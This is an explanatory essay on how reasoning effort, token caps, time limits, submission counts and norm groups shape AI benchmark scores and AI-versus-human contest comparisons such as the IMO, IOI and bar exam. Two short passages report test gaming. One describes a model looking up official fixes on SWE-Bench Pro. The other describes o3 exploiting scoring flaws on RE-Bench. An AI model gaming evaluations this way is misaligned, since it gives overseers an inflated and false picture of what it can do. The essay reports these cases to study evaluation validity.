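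Extra attempts are much more useful when there is a reliable outside check. Sun, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *What Effort Level Should I Choose?*, ran models at their lowest effort setting and retried at the highest only when a check showed that the first attempt had failed. GPT-5.6-sol solved 88.6 percent of Terminal-Bench tasks this way, compared with 83.0 percent when it always used the highest setting, and the total cost was 17.4 percent lower. Some improvement was almost guaranteed, because the model got a second chance at the tasks it had failed, like a student allowed to redo only the questions marked wrong.

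### Measuring the gains on one ability scale

*GIM* (Patel, Rezende and McClain, 2026) compares models in log-odds rather than percentages because strong models have less room to improve. The benchmark, from Meta, has 820 problems that combine widely available knowledge with several kinds of reasoning. In one problem, a letter dated 1955 has a ZIP code in its letterhead, and the model has to notice that ZIP codes began in 1963.

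Each model at each reasoning level counts as a separate examinee, as if GPT 5.4 at low effort and GPT 5.4 at high effort were two different people. Five AI judges give each answer a score from 0 to 1. The researchers convert the score to log-odds, y, after moving scores of exactly 0 or 1 slightly inward so that the logarithm is finite, and fit this equation:

y = a(θ − b) + γ + random variation

- θ (theta) is the examinee's ability.
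- b is the problem's difficulty.
- a is how sharply the problem separates strong examinees from weak ones.
- γ (gamma) is the judge's leniency.

Ability is measured in logits, the units of log-odds. If an examinee is expected to score 0.50 on a problem with a = 1, a gain of 1 logit raises the expected score to 0.73, a gain of 0.42 to 0.60, and a gain of 0.17 to 0.54.

The average gains differed by type of problem:

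| Type of problem | Low to medium effort | Medium to high effort |
|---|---|---|
| Spatial and intuitive | 0.42 | 0.12 to 0.13 |
| Quantitative | 0.37 | 0.22 |
| Logical | 0.31 | 0.26 |
| Following constraints | 0.17 | 0.21 |

Procedural problems also gained 0.37 in the first step. Under the researchers' finer labels, the gains from low to high effort ranged from 0.33–0.37 for geography, biology, chemistry and web search to about 0.8 for reasoning about time. More reasoning didn't lower the average for any label, but it helped least with knowledge and retrieval. A model that doesn't know when ZIP codes began is unlikely to work out the year by thinking longer.

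The gains also shrank at the top. Claude 4.6 Opus gained 0.92 logits from low to high effort, while GPT 5.4 Pro, the strongest model tested, gained only 0.012 from high to extra high, well within the margin of error.

These estimates treat failed or cut-off answers as missing rather than wrong. GPT 5.4's raw average fell from 0.620 at high effort to 0.616 at extra high because more of its answers failed, but its estimated ability rose slightly, from 1.21 to 1.23. Leaving out failures is fair if a server broke down, but if the model reached its output limit because it was struggling, leaving them out is more like ignoring the questions a student didn't reach. The median failure rate across configurations was 1.1 percent, and the highest was about 13 percent.

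*Tampered ML* (Ebadian, Alamdari and colleagues, 2026) reports that extra reasoning also helps models judge research. The study paired experiment plans from published machine learning papers with copies that each had one added flaw. Models had to pick the sounder plan in both presentation orders, so random guessing would succeed 25 percent of the time. On 1,000 pairs, every model became more accurate with more computation, but the gains diminished. Opus 5 at its lowest setting matched or beat most other models at their best settings, so extra computation usually did not make up for a weaker model.

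The test itself may cause some of the flattening in scores near the top. Human reviewers' verdicts suggest that only about 86 percent of the pairs of plans contain a real and consequential flaw. In the other pairs, even a perfect judge might not choose the plan that the test counts as right.

### When more reasoning lowers a score

*Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) found that higher effort failed to improve accuracy in 21 of 36 comparisons. Higher effort didn't necessarily lower accuracy in all 21, and small declines are often due to chance. For example, Sun and colleagues found that GPT-5.6-sol solved 76 of 89 Terminal-Bench tasks at high effort and 73 at extra high. At extra high, it failed eight tasks it had solved at high effort and solved five it had failed, but each task ran only once per setting. Repeated runs on another benchmark showed such reversals at about the rate expected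 from chance.

Zhou, Ling and colleagues (2026), in *When More Thinking Hurts*, controlled the length of reasoning more closely. When DeepSeek-R1-32B, an older open model, tried to stop early, they added the word "Wait" to make it continue, and they cut it off when it reached the budget. On 60 problems from the AIME, a US high school mathematics contest, its accuracy was:

| Reasoning tokens | Accuracy |
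|---|---|
| 500 | 28.2% |
| 2,000 | 37.8% |
| 4,000 | 46.5% |
| 8,000 | 53.8% |
| 12,000 | 55.8% |
| 16,000 | 54.9% |

The leveling off is clear, but the final drop is only about half a problem out of 60. Zhou and colleagues also report that after 8,000 tokens, more answers changed from right to wrong than from wrong to right. That is hard to reconcile with accuracy that was higher at 16,000 tokens than at 8,000. On another set of problems, extra tokens stopped helping at around 1,500 for the easiest problems and around 8,000 for the hardest.

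In *Thinking Past the Answer*, Caldarella, Talon and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model can lose a right answer by reasoning further within a single attempt. They interrupted the model's reasoning after every step, made it answer, and counted the cases where it gave a right answer at some point but ended with a wrong one. Among mostly small models that work with images and text, this happened on about 11 percent of multiple-choice questions and 24 percent of free-form questions.

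These rates don't measure how much accuracy a practical stopping rule would recover, because a system taking an exam doesn't know when it has reached the right answer. They also count lucky guesses along the way as right answers. Still, the result resembles the human studies in which extra time may have led people to change correct answers.

The best evidence that extra computation can hurt a recent model's performance comes from *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (2026). High reasoning effort raised the scores of five models by 2.7 to 5.7 points but lowered Kimi K3.1 Pro's by 3.7. On 28 tasks that tested whether it would notice a problem nobody had assigned to it, Kimi's success rate fell from 52 to 27 percent, even though it could solve the tasks alone at both effort settings. At high effort, it wrote more but used its tools less, 54 times per run instead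 of 89, and read less of the shared workspace that contained the problem. The extra reasoning seems to have made it concentrate on its own assignment.

More effort can also raise a score for the wrong reason. In SWE-Bench Pro, models try to fix faults in software, and the original version accidentally let them look up the official fix. Sun and colleagues report that GPT-5.6-sol looked it up on 15.9 percent of tasks at low effort and 75.0 percent at extra high effort. When they removed the old files and restricted internet access, the model's success rate at extra high effort fell from 77.3 to 59.1 percent. Bridgeman suspected that students did something similar on the SAT by working backward from the answer options.

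### Answers cut off at a token cap

Many evaluations cap the number of tokens in each answer. A model usually gives its final answer at the end, so if it reaches the cap first, there may be nothing to score. This is the closest AI counterpart to a question that a student doesn't reach. But a student's time limit covers the whole exam, so the unreached questions tend to be the last ones. A cap on each answer instead cuts off the model's longest answers, wherever they come in the test.

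Sometimes most of a model's answers are cut off. In *ArgGYM* (2026), a test of reasoning about arguments, two small Qwen models had 99.2 and 82.6 percent of their answers cut off, so their near-zero scores are weak evidence of how well they reason. In *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test* (2026), GPT-5 at medium effort had 3 to 25 percent of its answers cut off on a binary addition task, depending on how the numbers were written. Cut-offs were most common for medium-sized numbers, so GPT-5 could appear worse at these than at larger ones. Leaving out the cut-off answers would have raised accuracy at some sizes by up to 58 percentage points.

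Leaving out unfinished answers makes the score too high instead, because models tend to finish their answers to easier questions. A better remedy is to raise the cap on answer length until raising it further barely changes the score. In *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026), raising the cap from 256 to 1,024 tokens corrected 197 of 512 answers and made none wrong. In a separate test with 1,319 questions, raising it from 1,024 to 4,096 corrected no answers and made one wrong. Nearly all the answers in that test already fit within 1,024 tokens, so the average length grew by only 2.9 tokens.

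Stafford's speededness quotient, the share of lost points due to unreached questions, works better on AI tests than on most human exams, because a model that reaches its computation limit mid-reasoning usually gives no answer instead of a guess. A model that shortens its reasoning to answer before the limit would hide the limit's effect on its score, as students do when they rush.

### Are AI benchmarks speeded?

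By Cronbach and Warrington's definition, a benchmark is speeded for models if a larger budget changes their standing. Here is an invented example with 100 questions:

| Model | Correct with 2,000 tokens | Cut off with 2,000 tokens | Correct with 20,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 2 | 62 |
| B | 55 | 15 | 66 |
| C | 40 | 50 | 78 |

The ranking reverses from A, B, C with the small budget to C, B, A with the large one. With the small budget, model C was right on 40 of the 50 questions it finished, so its low score came mostly from reaching the limit before it could finish the others. A is still the best choice for someone who needs short answers, but C can solve the most problems when given the larger budget.

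Cronbach and Warrington's tau would not show this reversal. The correlation between the two columns of scores is almost −1, and the formula for tau multiplies two such correlations, so the minus signs cancel. Ignoring random error, tau would be about 0, the value for a completely unspeeded test. This hardly matters with people, because a longer time limit never reverses their ranking. For a small group of models, researchers should check the correlation itself.

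In *Who Thinks Best Depends on How Long You Let Them*, Guedes de Souza and Panisson (2026) looked for real reversals in ranking among four open models, using caps from 64 to 4,096 tokens. The clearest was on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. With a cap of 256 tokens, LLaMA-3.3 70B beat GPT-OSS 20B by 62.4 to 48.6 percent. With a cap of 4,096, GPT-OSS led with 94.9 percent, followed by Qwen-3 32B with 91.7 percent.

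The evidence from the other two benchmarks is weaker. On harder mathematics, LLaMA-3.3 led 63.3 percent to 48.2 percent with 1,024 tokens. GPT-OSS led 70.8 percent to 67.1 percent with 4,096, but that lead could be due to chance. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, the smallest model led at 512 tokens with only 21.2 percent, below the 25 percent expected from random guessing among four options. Even at 4,096 tokens, the cap cut off 59.7 percent of Qwen-3's GPQA answers. By Stafford's quotient, the cap accounted for at least 60 percent of the points Qwen-3 lost.

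A cap therefore penalizes models that write at length. *On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning* (2026) tested six other models with caps from 1,000 to 32,000 tokens. How well a model's score held up depended more on how briefly it normally reasoned than on its accuracy without a tight cap.

These caps are tiny by current standards, and evaluators who allow far more tokens may avoid such reversals on short questions. On long tasks, the limit can still affect scores at budgets of millions of tokens. McFadyen and colleagues compare testing models at the usual budgets to testing a human expert under severe time pressure. They found that newer models usually reach higher scores at large budgets, so a fixed budget may increasingly understate progress.

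### Do unequal gains amount to a differential boost?

Gains from higher effort differ widely, even between models with similar scores at low effort. On the GIM scale, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite scored −0.909 at low effort and Claude 4.5 Haiku scored −0.912. At high effort, Gemini reached −0.027 and Claude only −0.709. Subtracting Claude's gain from Gemini's, as in the formula for differential boost, gives a D of about 0.68 logits.

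"High" effort doesn't mean the same amount of computation for every model, so this apparent differential boost may reflect unequal increases in computation, as if one student got 10 percent more time and another got double. In Tampered ML, Gemini and GPT models wrote about ten times as many tokens at low effort as Opus 4.7 did. In *CoworkerBench* (2026), a test of AI agents in a simulated workplace, going from low to the highest effort raised the success rate by 26.3 points for Opus 5.5 and 13.5 for GPT-6.2 Astra. Some models used up to 56.9 times more reasoning tokens than at low effort, and those whose reasoning grew most gained most.

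Matching the number of tokens would fix that problem, but a more basic one would remain. Researchers look for a differential boost in students because a disability may impair an access skill and make a score too low. But a model that gains a lot from more reasoning may be better at using it, and on most benchmarks that skill is part of the ability being tested.

The closest parallel is a wordy model with a tight token limit. If the model has already found the answer and uses its last tokens on an unnecessary double check, brevity is an access skill, much like fast handwriting on an essay exam. If it needs those tokens to find the answer, a higher limit lets it do more of the reasoning that the test is meant to measure. Evaluators could often distinguish these two cases with Caldarella and colleagues' method, which makes the model answer from its unfinished reasoning.

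Differences between question types are easier to interpret, because the same models answer every type. Models gained most on problems they can work out and least on questions that depend on knowledge, much as students taking the SAT gained more in math than in verbal. This pattern is evidence about the questions rather than the test takers.

### How the human and machine curves compare

Like the medical licensing candidates, models tend to keep working after extra work has stopped helping, and can do so on a far larger scale. Sun and colleagues found that on tasks a model solved at every effort level, the highest level cost up to 42 times as much as the lowest.

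Students and AI models differ more among the weakest test takers. Students with low SAT scores gained nothing from extra time, partly because of the penalty for wrong answers. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite was one of the weakest models on GIM at low effort, yet it gained nearly as much as Claude 4.6 Opus. More reasoning can apparently help some weak models find a method that they miss at low effort, but a student who hasn't learned the method rarely discovers it in a few extra minutes.

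The curves also cover very different ranges. The medical experiment raised the time per question by at most 57 percent. A similar proportional increase for DeepSeek-R1-32B, from 8,000 to 12,000 tokens, added only 2.0 points, while the 24-fold increase from 500 to 12,000 tokens added 27.6. If scores barely change after a small increase, a test taker could therefore still gain much more over the whole range, especially if the starting limit was already generous.

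## AI and people on the same exams and contests

When an AI system takes a contest written for people, its score can be compared with those of the hundreds or thousands of people who have answered the same questions. But the developer often decides how long the system runs, how many copies work at once and which answers count. These decisions can raise the system's result from the human average to a gold medal.

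### The International Mathematical Olympiad in 2024 and 2025

The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) is an annual contest for students under 20. Contestants have 4.5 hours on each of two days to write proofs for three problems with pen and paper. Each of the six problems is worth 7 points, so the maximum score is 42.

In 2024 two Google DeepMind systems, AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2, solved four of the six problems and scored 28 points, a silver-medal result. According to *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard* (Luong and Lockhart, 2025), experts first had to translate the problems into formal languages such as Lean, in which a computer can check every step of a proof. The systems then ran for two to three days, roughly five to eight times the nine hours students had. Their score therefore doesn't show whether they would have won any medal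 in nine hours.

A year later, an advanced version of DeepMind's Gemini Deep Think solved five of the six problems and scored 35. It worked in ordinary language from the official problem statements and stayed within the 4.5-hour limit. Axios' *Google and OpenAI are vying for top AI mathlete* (2025) reported that OpenAI did not enter the contest but tested an experimental model on the same problems. Three former medalists graded that model's proofs for OpenAI and also gave it a score of 35. OpenAI said in its announcement, reproduced in *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold*, that the model worked in two 4.5-hour sessions with no tools or internet access.

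The cutoff for a gold medal in 2025 was 35 points, and 67 of the 630 contestants reached it. The two systems therefore tied with the lowest-scoring gold medalists, and they had no more clock time than the students did.

However, the exam did not separate strong systems well. Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) points out that five of the problems were easy to medium by olympiad standards, while the sixth was extremely hard. Any system that can solve the first five but not the sixth scores 35, whether it needs ten minutes or the full nine hours, so a developer could change the time limit a great deal without changing the score.

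### One system after one day, three days and seven days

ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, also took part in 2025, by invitation. Its system, Seed Prover, writes proofs in Lean, and human experts translated the problems for it. ByteDance Seed (2025), the company's research team, reports how long each proof took, which makes it possible to work out roughly how the score rose with time:

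| Time since the start | Problems fully proved | Points from full proofs |
|---|---|---|
| 2 seconds | 2 | 7 |
| 1 day | 2 and 5 | 14 |
| 3 days | 2, 3, 4 and 5 | 28 |
| 7 days | 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 | 35 |

By the deadline on the third day, Seed Prover also had a partial solution to Problem 1, which earned 2 points, so the IMO certified a score of 30. The team let the search continue, and Seed Prover completed the proof after four more days.

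The medal cutoffs that year were 19 points for bronze, 28 for silver and 35 for gold. The same system would have won no medal after one day, even with the 2 extra points. It reached silver after three days and would have reached gold after seven. If it had stopped after nine hours, as the students had to, only the geometry proof for Problem 2 would certainly have been ready.

ByteDance's paper *Seed-Prover* (2025) explains what the system did with the extra days. In the setting that uses the most computation, it first generates about 5,000 conjectures that might be useful for a problem. For a problem about an unknown function, one conjecture might be that the function never takes the same value twice. The system tries to prove or disprove each conjecture, using methods that can take an hour or two for a single statement, and saves the ones it proves. After several days, it has thousands of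 proved facts, and it uses a few hundred of the most promising to attempt the original problem. Problems 1, 3 and 4 needed this setting.

The system took longest on Problem 1, which is usually one of the easier problems. It finished Problem 3, normally one of the hardest, four days earlier. *Seed-Prover* notes that a problem's difficulty for people may not match the difficulty of proving it in Lean. The problems an AI system misses because of a time limit can therefore differ from the ones students miss, and equal scores may come from quite different sets of solved problems.

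Later descriptions of the result tend to omit the extra time. The results table in *Seed-Prover* lists four problems solved during the contest and a fifth afterwards, but the abstract mentions only that the systems took part in the IMO and fully proved five of six problems. In *Aristotle* (2025), a paper on its own system, the rival developer Harmonic credits Seed Prover with gold-medal performance, although the certified result was silver.

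In December 2025, ByteDance released a successor that proved the same five problems in 16.5 hours, according to Pandaily's *ByteDance Releases Math Reasoning Model Seed Prover 1.5* (2025). That is about a tenth of the seven days the first version needed, but still nearly twice the time students get. ByteDance Seed's *Seed Prover 1.5* (2025) attributes the improvement to further training, and those five months of development raised the score as much as four more days of searching had for the first version.

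### Terence Tao's objection

Terence Tao, a mathematician and former IMO gold medalist, responded to the 2025 results in posts on the social network Mastodon. Each country's six students travel with a team leader, and Tao asked readers to imagine leaders who changed the rules for their own teams.

A team leader might give the students several days for each problem, or keep to 4.5 hours but put them in an expensive time-acceleration machine that gives them months or years to work. The leader might also rewrite the problems in a more convenient form, allow computers and internet searches, let the six students work together, or warn them when an approach was unlikely to succeed. The leader could collect six solutions and submit only the best. If none was good enough, the team could withdraw without anyone learning that it had taken part.

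Although the students would still have written every proof themselves, Tao thought that a team too weak for bronze under the normal rules might win gold under some of these altered rules. He advised caution in comparing AI systems with one another or with the students unless someone other than the competitors had chosen the test method.

According to the companies' announcements, the OpenAI and DeepMind systems both worked in 4.5-hour sessions from the official problem statements, and OpenAI's used no tools. It is harder to rule out that the systems had the equivalent of extra time, because fast hardware and parallel copies can fit a huge amount of work into 4.5 hours. DeepMind described its system as exploring several possible solutions at once and combining them, which resembles six students working together. DeepMind also included general tips on olympiad problems in the system's instructions,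 although students get plenty of such advice in training. Neither company said in its announcement how much computation its system used. OpenAI had not entered the contest, so it could have withheld a bad result.

The organizers could not supply the missing details. The IMO's president, Gregor Dolinar, confirmed DeepMind's 35 points and praised the clarity of the proofs, but he said that the IMO could not validate the methods, "including the amount of compute used or whether there was any human involvement," according to Scientific American's *AI Took on the Math Olympiad—But Mathematicians Aren’t Impressed*. Luong and Lockhart acknowledge that the review covered only the submitted answers.

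The grading was also disputed. GDN Online reported that IMO judges certified the results of the companies that cooperated with them. In the blog post *IMO 2025* (2025), one of the contest's graders objects that asking a couple of individual graders to check some proofs is very different from official marking. The grader calls for an arbiter from outside the AI companies to set public test conditions.

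Emily Riehl's Scientific American article focuses on one of the altered conditions, that AI systems often generate several solutions and submit only the best. She thinks human scores would probably rise too if groups of students could do the same.

A defender of the AI results can reply that the system drafts and selects its proofs without outside help, submits one solution to each problem, and needs real ability to recognize a good proof. This is a fair defense of the claim that AI systems can now solve problems of this difficulty, because the proofs are public and their correctness doesn't depend on how many drafts came before them. It is less convincing as a defense of the claim that a system reasons as well as a gold medalist, because a medalist produces one line of reasoning in the time allowed, and the system may have produced hundreds.

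The same model can perform very differently under different test conditions. Riehl reports that five publicly available models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, took the 2025 problems in a separate test and produced no completely correct solution. Other researchers soon got Gemini 2.5 Pro to solve the first five problems, partly by adding short hints, such as a suggestion to use induction. They had changed several of the conditions on Tao's list.

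### Perfect scores in 2026

At the 2026 IMO in Shanghai, the Chinese social media company Xiaohongshu, also known as RedNote, achieved the maximum score of 42 with its AI model dots-note-3.0. The model is the lightest of three in its family, according to *RedNote’s AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad* (Chen, 2026). Huawei also announced a perfect score for its system Celia. Only seven of the 666 human contestants scored 42.

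The conditions were closer to what Tao had wanted. The Standard's *AI catches up with humans to score 100 at top maths contest* reports that companies received the problems only after the students had taken the exam and had to submit their solutions within a set time. Xiaohongshu said the rules prohibited human intervention and that it sent its solutions to the organizers for grading. But neither company's statement, as The Standard reports it, gives the time limit or the amount of computation used.

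Deedy Das, an investor, tried the same problems on four leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Axiom Math and Moonshot AI, and reported that each scored the maximum 42 points. With so many systems at the maximum, IMO scores no longer distinguish them, and more time can't raise their scores. Extra time for contestants could still change how the systems compare with people. About 1 percent of contestants scored 42 in nine hours, but some of those who solved five problems would surely have solved the sixth with a few more days.

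Some organizers now publish their terms in advance. For example, the International Olympiad in Artificial Intelligence's *Rules & Format* sets out the procedures, evaluation methods and ranking system for a separate track for AI models at its 2026 event.

### Coding contests that reward speed

In the International Mathematical Olympiad, a proof earns the same points whether a student finishes it in the first hour or the last minute. Codeforces, a website that hosts live programming contests, gives more points to people who solve a problem sooner. An AI system's speed therefore affects its score on Codeforces, and its developer has to decide how to measure the time it takes.

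*Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025) describes how OpenAI tested an early version of its reasoning model o3 on simulations of 12 contests that took place after the model's training data ended. A person works on one problem at a time, but a model can attempt all of them at once, which OpenAI considered an innate advantage. OpenAI reduced this advantage by ignoring o3's real speed. For each problem o3 solved, it received the median score of the people who had solved that problem in the contest after the same number of failed attempts.

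Suppose a problem starts at 1,000 points and loses 4 points a minute, and three people solve it after 20, 50 and 80 minutes. They get 920, 800 and 680 points. If o3 solves it in 5 minutes, it would get 980 points based on its own time, but OpenAI's method gives it 800.

With these borrowed times, o3 got a rating of 2724, at the 99.8th percentile of Codeforces participants. The rating predicts how often one competitor will finish ahead of another:

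P(A finishes ahead of B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

where R_A and R_B are their ratings. Against someone rated 2214, o3 would be expected to finish ahead about 95 percent of the time.

OpenAI estimated that o3's rating would have been even higher if it had been based on the model's actual speed. The model wrote many candidate programs for each problem and used a learned scoring function to choose among them. With enough machines, it can write them all in parallel, so the whole process takes little longer than writing the slowest candidate. A rating based on real times would therefore have depended partly on how many machines OpenAI had available. Using human times removed the effect of hardware, but the resulting rating doesn't show how o3 would have placed in a live contest.

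OpenAI's method gave o3 other advantages. It allowed ten submissions per problem and checked each against the full set of tests, whereas people see only the results of preliminary tests during a contest. OpenAI considers the difference small because the preliminary tests are usually strong and o3 rarely needed many tries.

The candidates that OpenAI discarded probably mattered more. On one problem, only 6 of 1,162 candidate programs were correct, so ten chosen at random would have had about a 5 percent chance of including a correct one. The scoring function ranked a correct program first, and o3 got credit for solving the problem on its first submission. A single run of the model would almost always have failed on problems like this one, so the 99.8th percentile describes a system that writes over a thousand programs and picks well among them.

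The same paper reports how much selection added for an earlier system, a version of OpenAI's o1 with extra training on programming. Its Codeforces rating was 1807, at the 93rd percentile. When OpenAI filtered out programs that failed the public tests, the rating rose to 2092. The full selection method raised it to 2214, at the 98th percentile, without further training.

### The International Olympiad in Informatics

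The same o1 system, called o1-ioi, competed live in the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), the programming counterpart of the IMO. On each of two days, contestants have five hours to solve three problems. They may submit up to 50 programs for each problem, see their results after each submission, and keep their best score on every part.

OpenAI's system had the same ten hours and 50 submissions as the human contestants. It scored 213 out of 600, at the 49th percentile. Choosing 50 of its candidate solutions at random would have averaged 156 points, so its selection method added almost 60.

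When OpenAI raised the limit to 10,000 submissions per problem, the score rose to 362, just above the gold-medal cutoff of about 360. The model's programming ability hadn't changed. Its candidates already included correct programs, and the larger limit meant it no longer had to pick them out. The number of submissions allowed accounted for the whole difference between an average contestant's score and a gold medalist's, which is a large gap among human contestants.

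OpenAI later ran o3 on the same problems, after the contest had ended. It scored 396 with only 50 submissions, which was a gold-level score within the contest's submission limit. At the 2025 IOI, an OpenAI system competed in an online track for AI under the same time and submission limits as the human contestants, and only five of the 330 humans scored higher.

Arrangements for AI entrants were still informal in 2025. Minutes from that July, published by IOI (2025), record that some AI companies had been invited to compete onsite without the committee's involvement. One member warned of the "immense backlash" at the IMO, which had centered on a lack of transparency.

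Alarifi and Alam (2026), in *How Prompt Style Affects AI Accuracy and Speed in Competitive Programming*, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at medium effort under much tighter limits than contestants face. They ran the model 81 times on each of three IOI problems, one each from 2022, 2024 and 2025. In each run, the model submitted one program and got no feedback. Its average scores were about 67, 31 and 25 out of 100. It beat the average contestant on one problem but fell short on the other two, and it scored below the average gold medalist on all three.

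These results probably understate how GPT-5.5 would do in the contest. On the 2025 problem, most runs scored about 20 or less, but 28 of the 81 did better. A contestant with a few good attempts among 50 would keep the points from those, while GPT-5.5's average includes every poor attempt. The wording of the instructions also mattered, with the average on the 2022 problem ranging from 58 to 79 across nine prompts. Alarifi and Alam list the human and AI conditions side by side and call their comparison descriptive, and the design supports little more than that.

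### GPT-4 and the bar exam

In March 2023 OpenAI announced that GPT-4 had passed a simulated bar exam with a score around the top 10 percent of test takers. This led to the best-known dispute over an AI system's percentile, though the dispute was not about time. US law graduates have 12 hours over two days to take the Uniform Bar Exam, which consists of 200 multiple-choice questions, six essays and two practical writing tasks. GPT-4 needed only a small fraction of that time because it came before the models that write out long reasoning.

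Eric Martínez, a researcher at MIT, asked whom OpenAI had compared GPT-4 with. The figure of about 90 percent seemed to come from people who took the exam in Illinois in February. Most law graduates first take the exam in July, and many of those who sit it in February have already failed once. They score well below the usual candidates, so a given score earns a higher percentile among them. Martínez estimated where GPT-4's score of 298 out of 400 would fall in other groups:

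| Comparison group | Percentile, whole exam | Percentile, essays |
|---|---|---|
| February test takers | About 90 | Not estimated |
| July test takers | Below 69 | About 48 |
| First-time test takers | About 62 | About 42 |
| People who passed | About 48 | About 15 |

GPT-4's answers and score were the same in every row. The result went from outstanding to average because the norm group changed, just as the same SAT score has a different percentile in each of College Board's two norm groups. Adjusting for GPT-4's speed would not have corrected the error.

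Martínez also reproduced GPT-4's multiple-choice score but doubted its essay score, because the graders had not followed the official procedure. Models have improved so much since GPT-4 that these percentiles no longer describe what AI can do. But even if a model got a perfect score, we would still have to decide which test takers to compare it with.

### A mathematics contest for people and o4-mini

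Most AI benchmarks have no norm because nobody has tested a large group of people on them under fixed conditions. Epoch AI, a research group, tried to provide one for FrontierMath, its collection of very hard mathematics problems. In 2025 it invited about 40 experts and exceptionally strong students and divided them into eight teams. Each team had 4.5 hours and internet access to work on 23 of the problems.

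The teams solved 19 percent of the 23 problems on average, while OpenAI's o4-mini solved 22 percent, a difference of less than one problem. The eight teams combined solved 35 percent, but this figure counts a problem as solved if any team solved it. That is much like allowing eight submissions per problem, an advantage o4-mini lacked.

The time limit was severe for the human teams. A team that tried every problem had less than 12 minutes for each, on questions that can take a specialist hours. Epoch AI expected that the teams would have done considerably better with more time. The contest therefore supports the claim that o4-mini slightly outscored these teams in an afternoon, but not that it was the better mathematician.

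Newer models solve far more FrontierMath problems than o4-mini or any of the teams did. A difference of one problem can't explain a gap that large, but the gap still doesn't show what people would score if they had a week.

### RE-Bench and the effect of more hours

To see how a comparison between people and AI changes with time, testers have to measure both at several time limits. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, did this in 2024 with RE-Bench, a set of seven research engineering tasks in machine learning. One task is to make a piece of code run faster on a graphics chip. METR collected 71 eight-hour attempts by 61 human experts and ran AI agents based on the leading models of the time.

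Each task has a numerical score, set so that the starting solution gets 0 and a strong reference solution gets 1. The results depended heavily on the total time allowed per task:

| Total time per task | Result |
|---|---|
| 2 hours | The best AI agents scored four times as high as the experts |
| 8 hours | The experts scored slightly higher |
| 32 hours | The experts scored twice as high |

The agents wrote and tested solutions more than ten times as fast as the human experts, which gave them an early lead. Many experts had produced little after two hours because they were still learning how the task worked. The experts kept improving after that, while the agents' gains slowed.

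For the experts, a budget of 32 hours meant the best of four eight-hour attempts, not 32 hours of continuous work. The agents often did better with many short attempts, so METR could split the same budget into dozens of runs and keep the best. Keeping the best was fair here, unlike on most exams, because people and agents could measure their own scores as they worked.

METR would have concluded that AI agents were far better than experts at this kind of work if it had tested only at two hours, and the opposite if it had tested only at 32 hours. Each conclusion would have been accurate for its time limit. The point where the experts caught up applies to the models of 2024, and later models can work productively for much longer.

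When METR ran OpenAI's o3 on RE-Bench in 2025, the model exploited flaws in the scoring in about 30 percent of its runs instead of doing the task as intended. With more capable models, extra hours could raise a score through such exploits rather than better work, as more effort did on SWE-Bench Pro.

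## When human norms apply to an AI score

If an AI system spends three days on a three-hour exam and scores at the 90th percentile of the human norm, people may draw three conclusions. The answer claim is that the system answered these questions correctly. The rank claim is that it would place at the 90th percentile among people. The ability claim is that it has the abilities of people at the 90th percentile. People often treat these as one claim, but each needs different evidence.

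Extra time doesn't weaken the claim that an AI system's answers are correct. A proof that took three days is as correct as one that took three hours. A careful report would mention the three days, because the system might fail with less time, but checking the answers doesn't require any information about human test takers.

The percentile ranks the system against people who stopped after three hours, so it is probably too high. Someone who knew how much people gain from extra time could correct the percentile.

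The ability claim also covers abilities the exam didn't test. A lawyer who did very well on the bar exam can probably also interview a client and notice that something is missing from the story. Extra time can undermine this inference if it lets a system reach its answers in ways that strong candidates don't. Seed Prover, for example, tested thousands of conjectures on the 2025 olympiad problems. Correcting the percentile wouldn't restore the inference. The ability claim can also fail for a system that kept to the time limit.

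Results from Vietnam's high school graduation exam show how easily a rank can change while the answers stay the same. *Measuring the Partial-Credit Gap* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) compares eight AI models with the students who took the same exam papers, including more than a million students in 2025. In one part of the exam, each question has four statements to mark true or false. Getting all four right earns 1 point, but getting three right earns only 0.50.

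Most benchmarks would give proportional credit, such as 0.75 for three out of four. That would put the open model Qwen3.5-27B at the 90th percentile in history, but under the official rule, which determined the students' marks, it is at the 77th. Marking a model more leniently than the norm group inflates its percentile, just as giving it more time can.

### Four premises behind a percentile

Reading an AI system's percentile like a person's requires four premises:

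1. More time would barely change the norm group's scores.
2. Speed is not part of the ability being tested.
3. The questions draw on the same abilities in people and in models.
4. The norm group is the right one for the comparison.

Only the first two are mainly about time. The rank claim depends mostly on who is in the norm group and how much they would gain. The ability claim needs all four premises.

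If more time would barely change the norm group's scores, an AI system that ran over the limit gained little advantage over that group by doing so. The SAT's verbal sections nearly met this condition, since 50 percent more time raised scores by less than 7 points. But that doesn't rule out a large gain from 24 times as much time.

How much this matters depends on the questions. A student who never learned the date of a treaty won't work it out in three days, but one who is stuck on an olympiad problem might solve it on the second day. Extra computation also tends to help models more on long reasoning problems, so the premise is least reliable where developers have the most reason to use a lot of it.

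A system that finishes early doesn't need this premise as far as time is concerned, because a student who hands in the paper after 20 minutes gets the same percentile as one with equal marks who stays to the end. But a system that finishes in three minutes may have made hundreds of attempts in parallel, which no student could do.

The premise that speed doesn't matter is hard to defend on exams whose makers have never said whether it does. A hospital might rely on a licensing score partly because slow candidates tend to fail, and a system that took three days would then look better than it should. But the hospital can measure an AI system's response time directly, so it doesn't have to infer speed from the exam score, and it may be able to pay for faster hardware if the answers come too slowly. Measuring response time separately still doesn't make the system's percentile valid on an exam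 that measures speed.

### Do the questions measure the same abilities?

Recent critics of AI testing have focused on the assumption that questions draw on the same abilities in people and models. *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead* (Sühr, Dorner and colleagues, 2025) compares giving a human test to an AI system with attaching a heart rate monitor to a robot arm. The monitor may display a number even though the robot has no pulse. Test makers choose and calibrate their questions on a particular human population, so a score from outside that population may not mean what it usually does.

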